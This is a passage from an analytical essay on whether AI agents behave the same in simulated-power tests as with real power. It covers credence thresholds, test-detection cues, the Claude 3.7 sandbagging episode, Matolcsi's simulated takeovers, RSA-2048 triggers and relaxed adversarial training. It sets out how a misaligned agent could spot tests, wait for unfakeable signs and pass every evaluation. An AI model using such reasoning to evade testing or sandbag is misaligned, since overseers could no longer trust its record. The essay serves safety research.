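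But these two burglars start with different belief states. Suppose the burglar with the bad tip has a credence of 0.95 that the diamond is under the bed, 0.01 that it is elsewhere in the house and 0.04 that it is not in the house. The other burglar also has a credence of 0.96 that it is in the house, but spreads this evenly over twelve hiding places, including under the bed. Both look under the bed first and find nothing. The credence that the diamond is in the house falls to 0.01/0.05, or 0.20, for the burglar with the tip, but stays at about 0.96 (0.88/0.92) for the other. Although they began equally confident that the diamond was in the house, their disagreement about where it was is enough to explain why only one of them keeps searching.

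Williamson's other example is a visitor who is about to knock on your door while you consider pretending to be out. If he knows that you are in, he will probably keep believing it when you don't answer, and take offence. If he has only a true belief that you are in, he is more likely to change his mind. Magnus and Cohen reply that what matters is whether his belief survives the silence. Suppose that a visitor who still thinks you are in takes offence 80% of the time, and one who has changed his mind never does. Suppose also that the belief survives in 90% of visitors who knew and in 50% of those who had only a true belief. Then 72% of those who knew take offence, and 40% of the others do. But among visitors whose belief survives, the rate is 80% in both groups, so the later belief screens off the earlier knowledge from the offence.

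Magnus and Cohen therefore propose that a true belief that will survive scrutiny explains conduct as well as knowledge does. They point out that knowledge can also be lost, since a visitor who knew that you were in might forget it or wrongly talk himself out of it. Logins asks what "will survive scrutiny" means. If it means only that the visitor is stubborn, it won't cover the many people who aren't stubborn but persist because they know. If it means that the belief would hold up against whatever an inquiry might bring, he suspects that it is a disguised reference to knowledge.

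Cases of false belief are more relevant to a deceived agent. Bernard Molyneux (2007), whose argument Logins reports, imagines that someone removes the diamond shortly before the burglar arrives. The burglar no longer knows that the diamond is there, but he still ransacks the house. *Reply to Holmen on Williamson* (2009) describes a physical duplicate of the burglar who has the same conviction, but whose belief is false because of an extremely improbable quantum event. The duplicate's behaviour is just as easy to predict. An agent on a good replica is in much the same position as the burglar in the house without the diamond.

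Logins answers that such cases show only that knowledge doesn't explain every all-night search, and that it may still explain the original one. He grants that the appearance of knowledge might explain what the duplicates do. That concession is enough for a tester, because a simulated-power test aims to produce the same conduct without the knowledge. The test can succeed even if knowledge best explains why an agent with real power acts as it does.

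Jens Kipper (2018) suggests that a belief lasting all night, rather than knowledge, could explain the burglar's search. He calculates that such a belief correlates more strongly with ransacking the house than knowledge on arrival does. Logins objects that a state can accompany an action without causing it. Someone might digest lunch throughout an afternoon walk, but the digestion does not explain the walk. Williamson was asking about the burglar's state of mind when he entered, before he had searched anywhere.

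That is a fair reply to Kipper, but it also limits what Williamson's examples can show about power. Both examples are about persistence, since an agent that acts now may later learn something that changes its mind. They give a reason to doubt the course-of-conduct claim, on which two agents behave alike from beginning to end, but no reason to think that the burglar with the diamond and the burglar without it would act differently at the moment of breaking in, when their belief states are the same.

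### Is the claim true by definition?

So far, "belief" has meant something separate from the action it explains. Some philosophers define belief partly by action. If they are right, the claim that belief settles action may be trivial.

In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, Frank Ramsey proposed to measure a degree of belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it. He imagines coming to a crossroads, inclined to think that one of the roads is right but not sure, and seeing someone across the fields whom he could ask. The further he is willing to walk to ask, the less confident he must be about the road.

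The same method works for the payment system. As before, let an agent value a successful transfer at 10, a transfer on a replica at −5 and doing nothing at 0. Someone offers to tell it, at a price, whether the accounts are real. With credence p that they are, it can expect 10p − 5(1 − p) from transferring the money without asking. If it buys the answer, it will transfer the money only when the accounts are real, so it can expect 10p minus the price. These are equal when:

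price = 5 × (1 − p)

An agent willing to pay up to 1 for the answer therefore has a credence of 0.8, and one willing to pay up to 2 has a credence of 0.6.

Suppose a tester skips this step. She watches an agent empty an account on a replica and infers from this that the agent believed the account was real. After many such tests, she reports that agents that believe an account is real empty it even when it is fake. No result could have contradicted her, because she counted an agent as a believer only if it took the money.

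*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), by Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni and colleagues, gives a more careful definition of belief for AI agents as a basis for defining deception, but the definition runs into a related difficulty. Under this definition, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would if it had observed that the proposition was true. The agent must also respond to the proposition, meaning it would act differently if it had observed that the proposition was false. Applying the definition doesn't require examining the agent's internals or relying on what it says.

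By this definition, an agent on a replica that believes the accounts are real is already acting as it would if it had observed that they were real, so most of the single-moment claim is built into the definition. The definition is harder to apply when an agent leaves the money alone. An honest agent would do this whether or not the accounts were real, so its choice is not evidence that it believes either. A thief that has spotted the replica would also leave the money alone, but it would take the money if it observed that the accounts were real, so it believes that they are fake. To tell the two apart, a tester has to know what each would do on observing that the accounts were real, which is what the test was meant to find out. She could tell the agent that the accounts are real and see what it does, but this works only if the agent believes her.

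The claim becomes a real prediction if the tester learns the agent's belief from one choice and uses it to predict another. The agent that will pay up to 1 for the answer has a credence of 0.8. If the payoffs are right, it should transfer the money when nobody offers it the answer, since transferring is worthwhile at any credence above one third. A failure to transfer would count against something the tester had assumed. So would transferring on the live system but hesitating on a replica that produced the same credence, and that hesitation would count directly against the single-moment claim.

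Choices depend on wants as well as beliefs, so a tester who guesses wrongly about one will misjudge the other. In the example, an agent with a credence of 0.2 that the accounts are real would expect to lose by transferring the money, since 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 is −2. A thoroughly honest agent that is certain the accounts are real would also refuse. Ramsey dealt with this by first finding a proposition whose truth the person didn't care about and to which they gave even odds. Bets on it show how much the person values different outcomes, and further bets can then reveal their other degrees of belief. A tester could likewise use choices unrelated to the accounts to measure how an AI agent values outcomes. This works only if the agent's aims stay the same across choices.

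Eric Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) also ties belief to dispositions, but to a much wider range of them. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so if asked, go to the fridge when they want one and feel surprised to find none. On his view, believing something means fitting enough of a pattern like this. An agent could fit most of the pattern for believing the accounts are real and still lack the disposition the tester cares about, so the definition doesn't guarantee a link between belief and theft. The view also allows for cases in between. An agent that checks every payee as carefully as if the money were real, but writes in its notes that it is doing an exercise, may not clearly believe either that the money is real or that it is doing an exercise.

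### Stated, represented and operative belief

An agent's stated belief is the easiest to observe, but the screening-off equation can fail if a tester uses it in place of operative belief. In the earlier example, agents acted in 46% of cases with real power and 34% with simulated power, only because the replica convinced fewer of them. If all of those agents had said the accounts were real, a tester who relied only on these statements would wrongly conclude that real power had changed their behaviour while their beliefs stayed the same.

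A language model's internal activity may also carry information about whether the model is in a test, even if the model writes nothing about it. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a particular property from the model's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. To find out whether it does, researchers can alter the information and see whether the model's choices change as they would if its belief had changed.

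The beliefs a model writes down may not be the ones that guide its actions. A model might write that it is in a simulation because such remarks are common in similar text, and then handle the accounts as though they were real. Or it might write nothing about a test and behave well only because it has recognised one. In some incidents of 2026, models wrote that they were in a simulation when they had real access, but this doesn't establish whether that belief guided what they did.

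People can also act against beliefs they sincerely hold. In *Alief and Belief* (2008), Tamar Gendler describes visitors to a glass-floored walkway high above the Grand Canyon. They believe it will hold them, or they would not step onto it, but they tremble and hang back. She calls the cause of this reaction an "alief", an automatic, habitual response that a sight or a word can set off regardless of what the person believes. She also discusses experiments by Paul Rozin and colleagues in which people were reluctant to use sugar from a bottle labelled as cyanide, though they had seen that it was only sugar and had attached the label themselves.

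An alief is a route from evidence to action that bypasses belief, as when the clerk still hesitates after a replica has fooled her. Someone who is sure that a missile drill is only a drill might still be slow to press a button marked "launch". Likewise, a language model that has concluded a server is fake might still be cautious because the server's name contains the word "production", a reaction it learned from its training text.

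Such a response doesn't always spoil a simulated-power test. If the replica uses the same server names as the live system, the names will trigger the same response on both, and the agents will still act alike. But the tester would be wrong to treat the caution as evidence that the model believed the server was real. The test would also fail if the response depended on something only the live system had.

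## Partial belief that the power is real

The yes-or-no claim fails when two agents both believe the accounts are real but only one is confident enough to act. How confident an agent has to be depends on what it stands to gain or lose.

### How much credence is enough

Take an agent deciding whether to misuse a power that may be fake. If the power is real, the agent gains G by using it. If the power is fake, testers catch it and it loses L. Leaving the power alone is worth 0. With p for the agent's credence that the power is real, using the power has an expected payoff of:

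p × G − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero when:

p > L / (G + L)

The agent in the earlier examples valued a successful transfer at 10 and a transfer on a replica at −5, which gives a threshold of 5/15, or one third. An agent that valued them at 1 and −9 would have a threshold of 0.9. It would leave the money alone at a credence of 0.6 and take it at 0.99.

The threshold can also be very low. If G is 100 and L is 1, it is 1/101, or just under 1%. Suppose this agent's credence that the power is real is 0.5% on a replica and 2% on the live system. On the replica, taking the money is worth 0.005 × 100 − 0.995 × 1, or about −0.5, so the agent leaves it alone. On the live system, taking it is worth 0.02 × 100 − 0.98 × 1, or about +1, so the agent takes it. Yet in both places the agent thinks it is almost certainly in a test, at odds of 199 to 1 on the replica and 49 to 1 on the live system.

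Suppose a tester records only whether the agent thinks it is in a test. The record is "yes" on both the replica and the live system, but the probability of theft is 0 on the replica and 1 on the live system. Yes-or-no belief therefore fails to screen off real power from action. The agent's exact credence does screen it off, because an agent on a replica that somehow reached 2% credence that its power was real would steal too.

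The limit based on total variation distance doesn't help this tester, because it depends on how often the two systems produce the same belief state. Here they never do, so the distance is 1 and the limit allows a gap of any size, even though the two credences are only 1.5 percentage points apart. Yet credences of 5% and 95% would lead this agent to the same action. A tester needs to know whether the threshold lies between the two credences, which may matter more than how close they are.

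Real attempts can also fail. If s is the chance that a real attempt succeeds and F is the cost of a failed one, the agent acts when:

p > L / (L + s × G − (1 − s) × F)

This holds only if s × G is greater than (1 − s) × F. Otherwise a real attempt is not worth making, even for an agent certain of its power. The employee in Carlsmith's example put her chance of success at 50-50. With the same odds and a loss of 20 from failure, a real attempt is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20, or 40, to the agent above. Its threshold rises to 1/41, or about 2.4%, and it now leaves the money alone on both systems. With a loss of 100 from failure, it would never act.

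Carlsmith calls an agent's dislike of failed attempts "failure aversion" and its dislike of what it would have to do along the way "inhibition". An agent that dislikes lying might count the lie as a loss of 1 even if the accounts turn out to be fake. That would raise the threshold from 1/41 to 2/41, or about 4.9%. Carlsmith argues that both factors matter much less for a superintelligent AI that could take over the world very easily and by many routes. It would hardly expect to fail, and it could probably find a route it didn't mind taking.

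For an AI like that, the threshold falls back towards L/(G + L). G may be enormous, which could help testers because even a poor replica might tempt the AI to act. But L may be large too, since an AI caught in a test may lose every later chance at real power. If it values those chances at 50 and success at 100, it won't act unless its credence that the power is real is above one third.

### Agents that behave worse in a test

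Not every agent behaves better when it suspects a test. One that cares only about real harm has no reason to hold back on a replica, and it may have some small reason to go ahead, such as finishing the exercise it thinks someone has set. Let g be what it gains by emptying a fake account and H what it loses by emptying a real one. It acts when:

p < g / (g + H)

If g is 1 and H is 100, the threshold is again 1/101, but this agent acts below the threshold instead of above it. With the same credences as before, the two agents mislead a tester in opposite ways:

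| | On the replica, at 0.5% | On the live system, at 2% | What the test suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that wants the money | Leaves it alone | Takes it | The agent is safe |
| Agent that cares only about real harm | Takes it | Leaves it alone | The agent is dangerous |

A mismatch in credence can therefore make a test too reassuring or too alarming. The tester can't simply adjust the result, because the direction of the error depends on the agent's aims, which the test was meant to reveal. She would do better to bring the credence on the replica up to 2%, which would correct the result for both agents. The second agent could still empty a real account if a live system looked enough like an exercise to push its credence below 1%.

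An agent that suspects it is being tested also has to guess what the testers want. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce reasoning that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 wrote while taking a biology test whose documentation said that a high score would prevent its deployment. The model recognised that it was being tested and planned to give some wrong answers. It then decided that the test might really be about whether it would cheat this way, and submitted correct answers. If this reasoning guided its choice, the model changed its plan without becoming any more confident that the situation was real. A full belief state has to include beliefs about what kind of test the agent might be in, because L depends on them.

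### The share of tests and the available cues

An agent's credence that its power is real depends partly on how common tests are. Suppose a company runs 99 tests for every real use, and the agent can't tell them apart from the scene. An agent that knows this should be 1% confident that its power is real, both in the tests and in real use. It will be nearly sure every time that it is in a test, but its conduct in the tests will still be a fair sample of its conduct in real use, because it doubts its power equally in both.

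Cues upset this balance. Some feature of the scene, such as an untidy list of suppliers, might be ten times as likely in real use as in a test. Seeing it multiplies the odds that the power is real by ten, from 1 to 99 up to 10 to 99, which is a credence of about 9%. If the cue appears in half of real cases and 5% of tests, then out of 10,000 cases:

| | Real cases | Tests | Credence that the power is real |
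|---|---|---|---|
| Cue present | 50 | 495 | 9.2% |
| Cue absent | 50 | 9,405 | 0.5% |
| All cases | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |

An agent with a threshold of 5% would misuse its power whenever it saw the cue and never otherwise. The same policy would therefore lead to misuse in 5% of tests and 50% of real cases. A tester who reported the 5% rate would underestimate real misuse by a factor of ten. She could get a better estimate by measuring misuse separately in tests with and without the cue, then estimating how often the cue appears in real use. This correction works only if every belief state that occurs in real use also occurs in some test, so it fails for cues that testers can't fake.

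Running more tests can also deter an agent. With n tests for each real case and no cues, its credence that the power is real is 1/(n + 1), which falls below the threshold once n is greater than G/L. If G is 100 and L is 1, 101 tests per real case would be enough to stop the agent, but it would take more than a thousand if the agent had seen the cue. This good behaviour would carry over to real use but would show little about the agent's aims. If the company later stopped testing and the agent found out, its credence would rise and it might begin to steal.

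### An agent that might be the copy

The figure of 1% is based on the assumption that the agent thinks it is equally likely to be in any of the hundred cases. That assumption isn't obviously right, even if the agent knows how many cases there are. An AI might know that engineers are running 99 copies of it on replicas and one on the live system, and still not know which copy it is. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty. It is uncertainty about who, where or when one is, and it can remain even when one knows all the facts about the world.

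In Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Dr. Evil plans to destroy the Earth from an impregnable battlestation on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false messages, tells him that it has put a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation, and that the duplicate is having the same experiences, including reading this message. The Force will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should have a credence of one half that he is the duplicate. If he wants to avoid torture more than he wants to destroy the Earth, he should surrender, even though his power is real and nobody has weakened it.

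To defend the equal split, Elga describes a man called Al, whom researchers duplicate in his sleep. They also toss a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. If it lands heads, they wake only Al, and if it lands tails, they wake only the duplicate. Elga claims that whoever wakes up has learned nothing about the coin and should still have a 10% credence in heads. But if he would otherwise have been 90% sure that he was Al, finding himself awake would raise his credence in heads to 50%, because the chance that the coin landed heads and he is Al (0.1 × 0.9) equals the chance that it landed tails and he is the duplicate (0.9 × 0.1). His credence stays at 10% only if he would otherwise have thought he was equally likely to be either man.

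The weak point is the claim that he learns nothing about the coin from waking up. Someone who trusts his memories of being Al will take waking up as good evidence of heads, and he will reject the claim for the same reason he rejects the equal split.

Elga limits his principle to people in the same possible world. He thinks it would be absurd to give equal credence to being yourself and being a brain in a vat with the same experiences just because such a brain is conceivable. The principle therefore supports the 1% figure only if the agent knows that the 99 tests exist. An agent that only suspects its makers of running tests also has to estimate how many there are.

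Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that principles like this usually confuse risk, where one knows the odds, with uncertainty, where one doesn't. He also imagines a thousand copies of a student in cells whose colours run gradually from green through blue, red and yellow back to green. No one could tell neighbouring cells apart, so the principle seems to require each student to think she is equally likely to be in either of two neighbouring cells, and therefore in any of the thousand. But a student looking at green walls can be sure that she isn't in the red cell. Weatherson grants that Elga has good ways to answer this. A series of replicas, each slightly cruder than the last, would raise the same problem for an AI.

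Weatherson adds that followers of Williamson would reject the principle, because they think evidence depends on what a person knows. On their view, an agent on the live system might have better evidence that its power is real than its double has, even though neither could notice the difference. That might justify the live agent in having a higher credence than its double. But it wouldn't explain how their credences would come to differ, and predicting what they will do depends on the credences they actually have.

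*Against Self-Location* (Adlam, 2024) argues that there is never a rationally compelling way to assign credences about which of several copies one is, and that in practice these credences simply express one's goals. An AI that wants the best total result for all its copies could compare policies without asking which copy it is. If all hundred copies take the money, one gains 100 and the others lose 1 each, for a total of +1. An AI that considered only its own prospects, with a 1% credence that it was the copy that gains, would also take the money. But an AI that didn't care what happened to copies on replicas would take the money however many such copies there were.

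### One policy for test and release

Developers can make use of an AI's inability to tell whether its power is real. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study a developer that can't punish an AI or restrict its options but can hide from it whether a task is real. The AI has what game theorists call imperfect recall, which *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes as forgetting information it once had. The tests will expose a misaligned AI if it misbehaves often, an effect Chen and colleagues call screening. If it misbehaves rarely enough to pass, it will do little harm after release, which they call disciplining. They find that with enough tests a developer can achieve one or the other as fully as it likes.

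Kovařík and colleagues put numbers on this with their example of the coding assistant, which goes on to 10,000 real tasks if it passes all 1,000 tests. This time the assistant can't tell tests from real tasks, so it has to choose a single probability x of writing insecure code and use it everywhere. If it cares only about how much insecure code it writes after release, it maximises:

(1 − x)^1,000 × x × 10,000

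The first factor is the assistant's chance of passing every test, and the rest is the amount of insecure code it can expect to write if it passes. The best value of x is 1/1,001. At that rate, the assistant has about a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it will write insecure code in about 10 of its 10,000 tasks. With ten times as many tests, the best value of x would be about a tenth as large, so its chance of passing would still be about 37%, but it would then write insecure code in only about one task.

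The assistant may also value honest work. By Kovařík and colleagues' formula, if it values writing secure code after release even a thousandth as much as writing insecure code, it does best to behave perfectly. Such a small value can make a large difference because a single slip in testing would lose the assistant all 10,000 tasks.

These results assume that testers notice every piece of insecure code. Kovařík and colleagues point out that a misaligned assistant would choose harm that testers can't recognise if it could find any, and more tests would not prevent this. Partial cues are less of a problem for screening, since Chen and colleagues find that tests can still expose a misaligned AI that has some information about whether a task is real. They also find that if the developer can't commit in advance to a testing procedure, testing helps only if the AI has imperfect recall.

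### Matolcsi's simulated takeovers

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) includes a related idea called anthropic capture, in which an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation tries to behave in ways its simulators would reward. David Matolcsi turned this into a detailed proposal in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. He imagines a human civilisation that spreads through space after building a superintelligent AI that does what people want. He suggests that the civilisation should use some of its resources to simulate many societies about to build a superintelligent AI, and let a misaligned AI take over in each one.

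The simulators would then watch what the AI did with its apparent power. To earn a reward, it would have to leave people alone and change its own code so that it would never harm the humans on Earth, all before it became clever enough to find out whether it was in a simulation. The simulators would then reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. An AI that harmed people, or tried to find out whether it was simulated before changing its code, could expect at best a server to run on.

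The point of all this is to influence an AI that takes over in reality and can't rule out that it is in one of the simulations. Sparing the Earth costs it one planet if its power is real and gains it ten if it is in such a simulation. With q for its credence that it is in a simulation that will pay, sparing the Earth is worthwhile when:

10 × q − (1 − q) × 1 > 0

This holds when q is above 1/11, or about 9%. But q is the product of several credences. The AI might have a credence of one half that it is in a simulation, one half that the simulators are friendly to humans if so, and one half that friendly simulators will reward it. Then q is 12.5%, which is just enough. If the last credence fell to 0.3, q would be 7.5%, and the AI would use the planet for something else.

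Matolcsi lists several ways the proposal could fail. An AI might not take the idea of simulation seriously, or might think that the simulators could want almost anything. It might kill many people while taking over, because winning the race for control would matter more to it than a larger reward. It might also lose far more than one planet by leaving the Earth alone, because this would delay its expansion into space. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay could make up to a hundred-millionth of the reachable universe inaccessible to the AI, and he suggests that the simulators should raise their offer to make up for this loss.

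Commenters on the post disputed the AI's credence and its payoffs. Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, argued that people today have no way to bind their descendants, who will already be safe and may not want to give up ten planets. He compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi answered that a child who vowed to spend one part in a hundred million of his future wealth on toys would probably keep his word. Another commenter thought that a young AI would put the chance of the simulators keeping their promise at one half and still want the deal.

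Lucius Bushnaq replied that an AI that had taken over could run simulations of its own, making young AIs more confident that they could safely ignore humans. If each of these simulations gave one planet to an AI that ignored humans, there would have to be more than ten of them for every human-run simulation to cancel out the humans' offer. Matolcsi thought that humans could offer more than such an AI, because some people would give up far more than one planet to save the Earth, while an AI that only wanted as many planets as possible would not.

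Nate Soares, whose earlier essay on the subject Matolcsi had criticised, objected that the number of simulations does not matter in itself. An AI that cares about the whole universe will consider its total gain, so it will value ten planets in each of a million simulations the same as ten million planets in one. Matolcsi accepted this for an AI that maximises its expected gain, but he thought that the first AI to take over might instead care how likely it was to be in a simulation. This is close to Adlam's point that credences about which copy one is depend on one's goals. If Soares is right about the AI's goals, running more simulations would achieve nothing unless the simulators also gave the AI more in total.

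Soares also doubted that anyone would have enough to offer. He used the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which different outcomes occur in different branches of reality. If survival depended on 75 fifty-fifty events all going the right way, the surviving branches would be so rare that they could barely offer a single star for the rest. Matolcsi replied that survivors could come from branches that had split off long before, and that if the outcome was so fixed, work on AI safety would hardly be worth doing. Soares answered that people can be unsure which way the outcome is fixed and still have good reason to act.

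Their disagreement narrowed when they tried to set the terms of a bet. Soares withdrew an argument that simulators would waste most of their effort on AIs that never existed, and he accepted that the chance of someone paying out of obligation was not vanishingly small. He still thought the proposal amounted to hoping that aliens would buy humanity from the AI, with no guarantee that they would treat people well.

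Matolcsi expects that even if an AI accepted the deal, its credence in being simulated would fall as it spread through space, because simulating so large a world would seem less and less plausible. It would then be increasingly sure that it had given up a planet for nothing. The humans on Earth would be safe only if the AI could not undo the change it had made to its own code.

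## Signs of real power that a simulation cannot produce

Testers can correct for a cue that is rare in tests, but they can't correct for one that no test can contain. An agent that misuses its power only when it sees such a cue will pass every test, whatever its aims.

### The factors of RSA-2048

Suppose a model behaves well until it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048, and badly from then on. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public contest, the RSA Factoring Challenge, and nobody is known to have found its factors. This is the standard example. It comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who wanted a way to guarantee that a model would never behave unacceptably, even in the worst case, and Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) discusses it.

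The model can check a claimed answer by multiplying the two numbers, which takes a computer a fraction of a second, but finding them is far harder. SciTechDaily reports that a team from France and the United States factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number, using 2,700 years of computing time on powerful processor cores. The team spread the work over tens of thousands of machines and a few months. RSA-2048 is about two and a half times as long, and the effort grows much faster than the length.

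A large enough quantum computer could factor a 2048-bit RSA number. In 2025, Craig Gidney of Google estimated that a machine with fewer than a million error-prone qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, could do it in less than a week. In 2019, he and Martin Ekerå had estimated that it would take 20 million qubits. Even the smaller machine was far beyond anything that existed in 2025, and Gidney's estimate doesn't include a date by which one will be built.

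Even a tester who understood the model perfectly and knew exactly what would make it misbehave couldn't make it do so. If someone publishes the factors while the model is in use, it will start to misbehave.

The factors prove only that someone has factored the number, not that the accounts in front of the model are real. Once the factors are public, any tester can copy them into a replica. They are useful to a misaligned model because it can infer from them that any tests from before their publication are over. Developers could keep testing copies of the model with the factors included, but the copies already in use might come across the factors on the same day as the testers do.

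### How a sign can produce certainty

An agent that sees a sign should multiply its odds that the power is real by:

P(sign | real) / P(sign | test)

In the earlier example of an untidy list of suppliers, this ratio was 10, which raised a credence of 1% to about 9%. If a sign instead appears in one real case in a thousand and one test in 100 million, the ratio is 100,000, and the same 1% becomes 99.9%. If the sign can't appear in a test at all, seeing it raises the agent's credence to 100% from any starting point above zero.

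If an agent is certain its power is real because it has seen signs that no simulation can produce, its belief still settles what it does at that moment. But no staged scene can make an agent certain in this way, so no test shows what it would do.

A rare sign hardly affects the limit based on total variation distance. If it appears in one real decision in a million, it adds at most one in a million to the distance at any single moment. That is little comfort if one act would be a disaster. Over ten million independent decisions, the chance that the sign appears at least once is:

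1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000

This is about 99.995%. Copies of a model would not even learn the factors of RSA-2048 independently, because the news could reach all of them in the same week.

The more common a sign is in real use, the more its absence suggests a simulation. If the live system shows the sign 80% of the time and the replica never does, its absence divides the odds that the power is real by five. An agent that began at even odds would then put the probability that its power is real at about 17%. The absence of the factors of RSA-2048 is almost no evidence, because real systems don't contain them either, so the agent can stay as unsure as before and wait.

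Even without special signs, a clean record in tests can prove less than it seems to. Hubinger considers a model that has behaved acceptably in n tests and will face m real cases of the same kind. If the tester began by treating every possible rate of good behaviour as equally likely, the chance of at least one unacceptable act in real use is:

m / (m + n + 1)

With 1,000 clean tests and 10,000 real cases, this is about 91%. With a million clean tests, it falls to about 1%. But the formula assumes that the model can't tell the tests from the real cases, so it doesn't apply to a model that is waiting for a sign that its power is real.

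### Four kinds of sign

Some results take too much computation for a simulation to produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048. Hubinger's other example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. A tester knows that RSA-2048 has factors, so an input containing them is possible. But nobody knows whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis exists, so a tester can't show that a model waiting for one would ever misbehave.

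**A world too large or detailed to imitate.** An agent with access to a company's archive might open any of 20 million emails and follow a name in one of them to a personnel file, an old invoice and a photograph. A tester who invents the archive has to write all of this in advance or make it up on request without contradicting herself. A company can avoid the problem by copying its real archive, if it is willing to expose the contents to an agent it doesn't trust, but it can't copy a whole country for an agent that believes it has taken one over.

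**Live records and people who respond independently.** A replica can pass on today's news and share prices, because they are the same whatever the agent does. Responses to the agent are harder to reproduce. If the agent sends a supplier one cent and asks her to publish the payment's reference number on her own website, the tester must either fake the supplier and her website or let the payment go through, which gives the agent a little real power. A future date is also hard to fake convincingly. Hubinger notes that a model could wait for a particular year, such as 2030. A tester in 2026 can type "2030" at the top of a page, but she can't supply that year's news.

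**A replica may lack details the tester doesn't know about.** Suppose a faulty update has made the live payment system reject names with apostrophes, and the agent has read old emails in which clerks complain about it. Engineers who build a replica from the manual will leave out the fault, though they could easily reproduce it if they knew about it. They can miss fewer such details by building the replica from the live system's own code and data, but they can't list the ones they have missed.

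When testers can't reproduce a sign of real power in a simulation, they may be able to keep it from reaching the model in real use. Hubinger suggests using a model only in situations that it can't distinguish from training. Most businesses could filter out pairs of 300-digit numbers without losing anything, although someone could get the factors past the filter by splitting them across several documents. Keeping out independent people would be much more disruptive, since many AI agents are used specifically to deal with them.

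### Describing a situation instead of producing it

Developers often look for rare misbehaviour through adversarial training. An adversary, either a person or another model, searches for inputs that make the model behave unacceptably, and training penalises that behaviour. Honest mistakes and failures to do anything useful don't count as unacceptable. If a model misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, the adversary would have to include those factors in an input to trigger this.

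Christiano proposed relaxing the adversary's task so that it only has to describe an input, not produce it. For example, anyone can write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing them. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. The tester asks what the model would do if it received an input matching the description, rather than watching what it does.

Without some limit on the descriptions, the adversary's task would be too easy. It could describe "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", and even a good model would fail, because the description already includes the bad result. Christiano therefore wanted descriptions that a good model can easily handle but that still make a bad model easy to catch.

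Hubinger replaces the limit with probabilities. His version works in four steps:

1. The adversary looks for a description on which the model is likely to behave unacceptably.
2. An overseer estimates the probability that real use will produce an input that fits the description.
3. The overseer estimates the probability that the model would behave unacceptably on such an input.
4. Training penalises the model by the product of the two probabilities.

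Suppose the overseer estimates a 2% chance that the factors will turn up in real use, and a 90% chance that the model would then misbehave. The penalty is 0.02 × 0.9, or 1.8%. Angry customers are certain to turn up, but if they have only a 0.1% chance of provoking misbehaviour, the penalty for that description is 0.1%. The adversary would therefore choose the factors, even though nobody can show them to the model.

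The adversary can now write "an input on which the model behaves unacceptably" and the method still works. The second probability is then 1, and the difficulty moves from the adversary to the overseer, who has to estimate how likely such an input is. For any description, the product is at most the model's overall chance of misbehaving, and it equals that chance if the description covers every case of misbehaviour.

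Hubinger proposes a way for an overseer to estimate what a model would do with an input that nobody can produce. In his scheme, the adversary and the overseer are both stronger versions of the model, such as a person who can consult it while working on the question. He argues that a condition the model can't detect won't affect its behaviour, so the overseer needs to consider only conditions the model can detect. Since the overseer has access to all the model's information, it should know about those conditions too.

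But an overseer built from a misaligned model may be misaligned too. Hubinger suggests using an older version of the model that the developers already trust. If a new version would need at least ten training steps before it could deceive the old one, the old one could inspect it after nine. If the old version found a problem, it could search back through those steps for the one where the problem began, and the developers could retrain from just before it.

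The overseer also has to be right when it judges a model safe. For every dangerous model, the adversary must be able to find a description that makes the overseer doubt the model. Hubinger thinks this is manageable if the overseer distrusts any model whose workings it can't follow. But an overseer that distrusts everything will never approve a model, so developers must also be able to find a safe model that can show it is safe. He considers this last condition the most critical.

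### Reading a model's insides

To meet these conditions, the overseer must be able to see what the model knows about the world, which factors most affect its decisions and what its goals are. The overseer must also work out from the model's internal structure how it would act in situations that nobody can create.

A model that changes its behavior when its input contains the factors may be detectable before that happens. Any input could contain them, so the model has to check every one, including those in tests, where the check always fails. A tester who could read the model's internal activity might notice it multiplying long numbers for no apparent reason. She might also alter its internals so that the check succeeded, and see what the model did.

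This approach is limited because the same check can take many forms, and working out whether two tangled computations do the same thing can take an enormous amount of computation. There may also be no check to find. Hubinger discusses a model that is not deceptive now but would become so if it had more time to think or knew more about its situation. Similarly, a model might have no plan involving RSA-2048 and work out what the factors mean only when it sees them. The tester would then have to predict a line of reasoning that the model has never followed.

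*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) made progress on the related problem of behaviour that is rare but not tied to a sign that cannot be faked. It estimates the risk that a model will, for example, give someone working instructions for making chlorine gas after a very large number of attempts. According to Anthropic's summary, *forecasting rare behaviors*, the researchers first measured how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful response, then looked at how the highest risk grew as they tried more prompts. The growth followed a power law, so they could test a few thousand prompts and estimate the worst risk among millions.

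This method needs a trend that begins in the test prompts, and the factors of RSA-2048 wouldn't provide one. A model that checks for them by multiplying every pair of numbers it sees would be no closer to finding the sign in two wrong numbers than in text with no numbers. The risk from that plan would be zero whether the test used a thousand ordinary prompts or a million.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, works on estimating such risks from a model's internal structure. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains why searching for bad inputs is not enough. Users may find inputs that the testers missed, either by chance or by searching with more resources. An intelligent system may also hold back when it suspects that it is in training. If catastrophic behaviour is extremely rare, finding even one example can take more computing power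 than the testers have.

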